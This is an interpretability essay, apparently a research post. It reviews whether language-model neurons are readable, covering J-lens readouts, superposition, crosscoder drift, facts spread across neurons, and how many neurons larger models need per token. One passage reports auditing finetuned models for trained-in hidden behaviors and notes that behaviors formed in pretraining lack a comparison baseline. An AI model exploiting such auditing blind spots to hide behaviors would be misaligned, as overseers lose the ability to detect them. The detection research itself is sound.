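To interpret that vector, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the idea is to nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer moves in response. Averaging the responses over many prompts and positions gives a matrix *J*ₗ for each layer *l*. If **w** is the vector a neuron writes and *U* is the matrix that turns the final layer's activations into token scores, the neuron's readout is

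*UJ*ₗ**w**.

This gives one number per token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest numbers are the ones the neuron tends to promote. For neuron 2760, with the sign reversed, "John" is one of these tokens.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neurons that Chen and Olah described as in superposition with the residual stream would count as doing this. If such neurons are rare in larger models, then neurons and the stream rarely share a computation in this way.

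The low rate applies to contributions that the lens can detect. Suppose that 100 neurons in different layers each add 1 unit of their own concept and 0.05 units of the same hidden feature. The hidden feature reaches a total strength of 5, but in each neuron's output it is only a twentieth as strong as that neuron's own concept. An inspector who read the highest-scoring words for each neuron would label all 100 sensibly and miss the feature. Luger and colleagues worried about the same gap for weakly active attention heads.

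Averaging can also remove a real effect. If a vector raises a token's score by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half, the lens gives zero. Some contexts also add more noise than others. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, and mostly discards those that give poor readouts. It was better at revealing intermediate results in a model's reasoning. Repeating the neuron study with this lens would help show whether noise had hidden any second concepts.

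### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap also added neurons' outputs at layers other than their own, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, a vector that means "John" when a neuron writes it at layer 28 would mean much the same at most other layers.

This need not contradict the crosscoder results from 2024, in which most features changed direction substantially from layer to layer, because the two studies measure different things. A crosscoder's direction for a feature describes everything in the residual stream at that layer that rises and falls with the feature, and a neuron's output is only one part of that total. Shone and Dunlap list the crosscoder work among the sources of the objection they were testing.

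Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes a vector for "Switzerland" with length 1. Three later layers add vectors for "Alps", "Zurich" and "franc", also with length 1 and at right angles to each other and to "Switzerland". If these concepts always occur together, a crosscoder can treat them as one feature. The feature's direction starts as "Switzerland" alone and ends as the sum of all four vectors, which has length 2 and points 60 degrees away from where it started. The sum still contains the original "Switzerland" vector, and that vector's meaning hasn't changed.

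Drift could also come from a real change of coordinates, in which later layers use a different direction for "Switzerland". Moving the original vector to a later layer would then change its effect. Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that this happens less than the crosscoder directions alone would imply. Some change is still possible, because the result holds only roughly and only for most layers. To compare the two directly, one could take a drifting crosscoder feature, subtract what the neurons in between wrote, and check whether the original direction remained.

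A fixed basis for writing makes it easier for layers to share features in superposition, so finding one is not evidence against such sharing. If neurons in layers 10 and 20 both write "John", their outputs add up just as they would in a single wide layer. A fixed basis also makes the sharing easier to find. If the 64 noisy neurons in the earlier example all wrote in nearly the same direction, an investigator could search every layer for that direction and add up the results.

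The search would work poorly if each neuron also wrote several unrelated concepts, because every readout would then be a mixture. A computation is therefore hardest to inspect when it is spread over layers and each neuron's own output is unreadable. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that unreadable outputs are uncommon for the concepts the J-lens can read.

Moving outputs could also help test for multi-step circuits. If an experimenter removes a neuron's output at layer 4 and adds it back after layer 7, layers 5 to 7 can't read it but the rest of the model can. This would be one way to run the hand-off test that Lange and colleagues proposed. The move can break the behavior even if the vector keeps its meaning, because that meaning doesn't show which layers needed to read the vector.

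### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model seemed to recall it through several interpretable paths.

A hypothetical example shows how this could work. Suppose a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, and three neurons in different layers respond:

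| Neuron | Matthew | Mark | Luke | John | Paul | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12: names of the Gospels | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 18: authors of letters in the Bible | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Layer 24: people at the crucifixion | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

No neuron gives the answer alone, because each raises at least two names equally. Deleting any one neuron still leaves John ahead by 4 to 2, and an experimenter has to delete two before John loses the lead. Each neuron has a sensible label, and an investigator can explain the answer by adding up the rows.

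Having to change many neurons therefore doesn't show whether they are redundant or share the work. In this example they share it, but if three neurons each wrote only "John", the answer would also survive deleting any one of them. The experiment would have to test smaller groups of neurons as well, to see which are enough to produce the answer.

Whether the John neuron is an example of superposition depends on what counts as a separate computation. The neuron helps with at least two facts, and each fact seems to depend on several neurons. If every fact is a separate computation, this meets both conditions for superposition. But the neuron does the same thing for both facts, much as a program can call one function from several places. Inspecting the neuron shows that it promotes "John", but not which John the text is about.

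Reusing neurons in this way gives a model many combinations. With 100 neurons, there are 161,700 possible groups of three. In principle, a model could use far more groups than it has neurons, though groups that overlap too much would interfere. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) also considers how language models could store more facts than they have neurons without superposition. Linsefors expects models to compress features in the residual stream, where space is short, but not in their MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

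Linsefors also cites the four-layer language model that Goodfire researchers split into pieces by parameter decomposition. They found fewer active MLP pieces than MLP neurons. If the MLPs computed many more functions than they have neurons, one might expect more pieces than neurons. The comparison is only suggestive about sharing across layers, because a function shared by two layers appears as at least two pieces.

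Shone and Dunlap then tested whether reading neurons helps with safety work. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original could also help an auditor find hidden behaviors trained into the finetuned model.

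Those hidden behaviors were easier to locate than most because the auditor had an original model to compare with. For a behavior that developed during the model's first training, the auditor would have no such model for comparison.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, examines how the sparsity result changes with model size. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measures how many neurons the model has to keep at every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment.

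In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
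| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the rise could come from the standard itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms. If the loss falls from 3 to 2, the allowed increase falls from 0.087 to 0.058, and the larger model has to preserve its predictions more exactly.

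These numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Those neurons explain one choice, such as "is" or "are", while the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model have to preserve the model's probabilities for every possible next token. An investigator with a specific question may need only a small part of the 286,000, but someone looking for any hidden computation doesn't know which part to read.

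The reply also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If you count the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts together, the model needed 12% of them.

The router may also account for some of the apparent readability. It sorts tokens before the expert neurons receive them, which could help explain why those neurons seem unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

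### From readable neurons to complex behavior

Other researchers quoted in the news report on Cammarata's essay objected that readable neurons are still far from an explanation of what a model does. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much. Cammarata agreed that it was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

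That question matters most for computations spread over layers. The table about the fourth Gospel is easy to read because the neurons' contributions add up to an answer. In a longer chain of reasoning, later neurons respond to combinations of earlier neurons' outputs, and attention heads carry the results between positions. Accurate labels for all the neurons involved would not show which combinations mattered or in what order. Circuit tracing can supply some of this information, as in the example of cities and capitals, but subject–verb agreement and state capitals are both simple tasks with a single known answer.

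The choice of text could also make neurons look more readable than they are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for when a model does something unexpected, and asks for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts, unusual tokens that cause strange behavior, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

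Patterns that a model learns from its prompt would be an especially useful test for shared computation. An experimenter could invent a random set of rules, show the model a series of observations that follow the rules, and ask for the next one. No neuron could have learned a description of those rules during training, so the experimenter would have to explain a correct answer by how existing neurons and attention heads combine.
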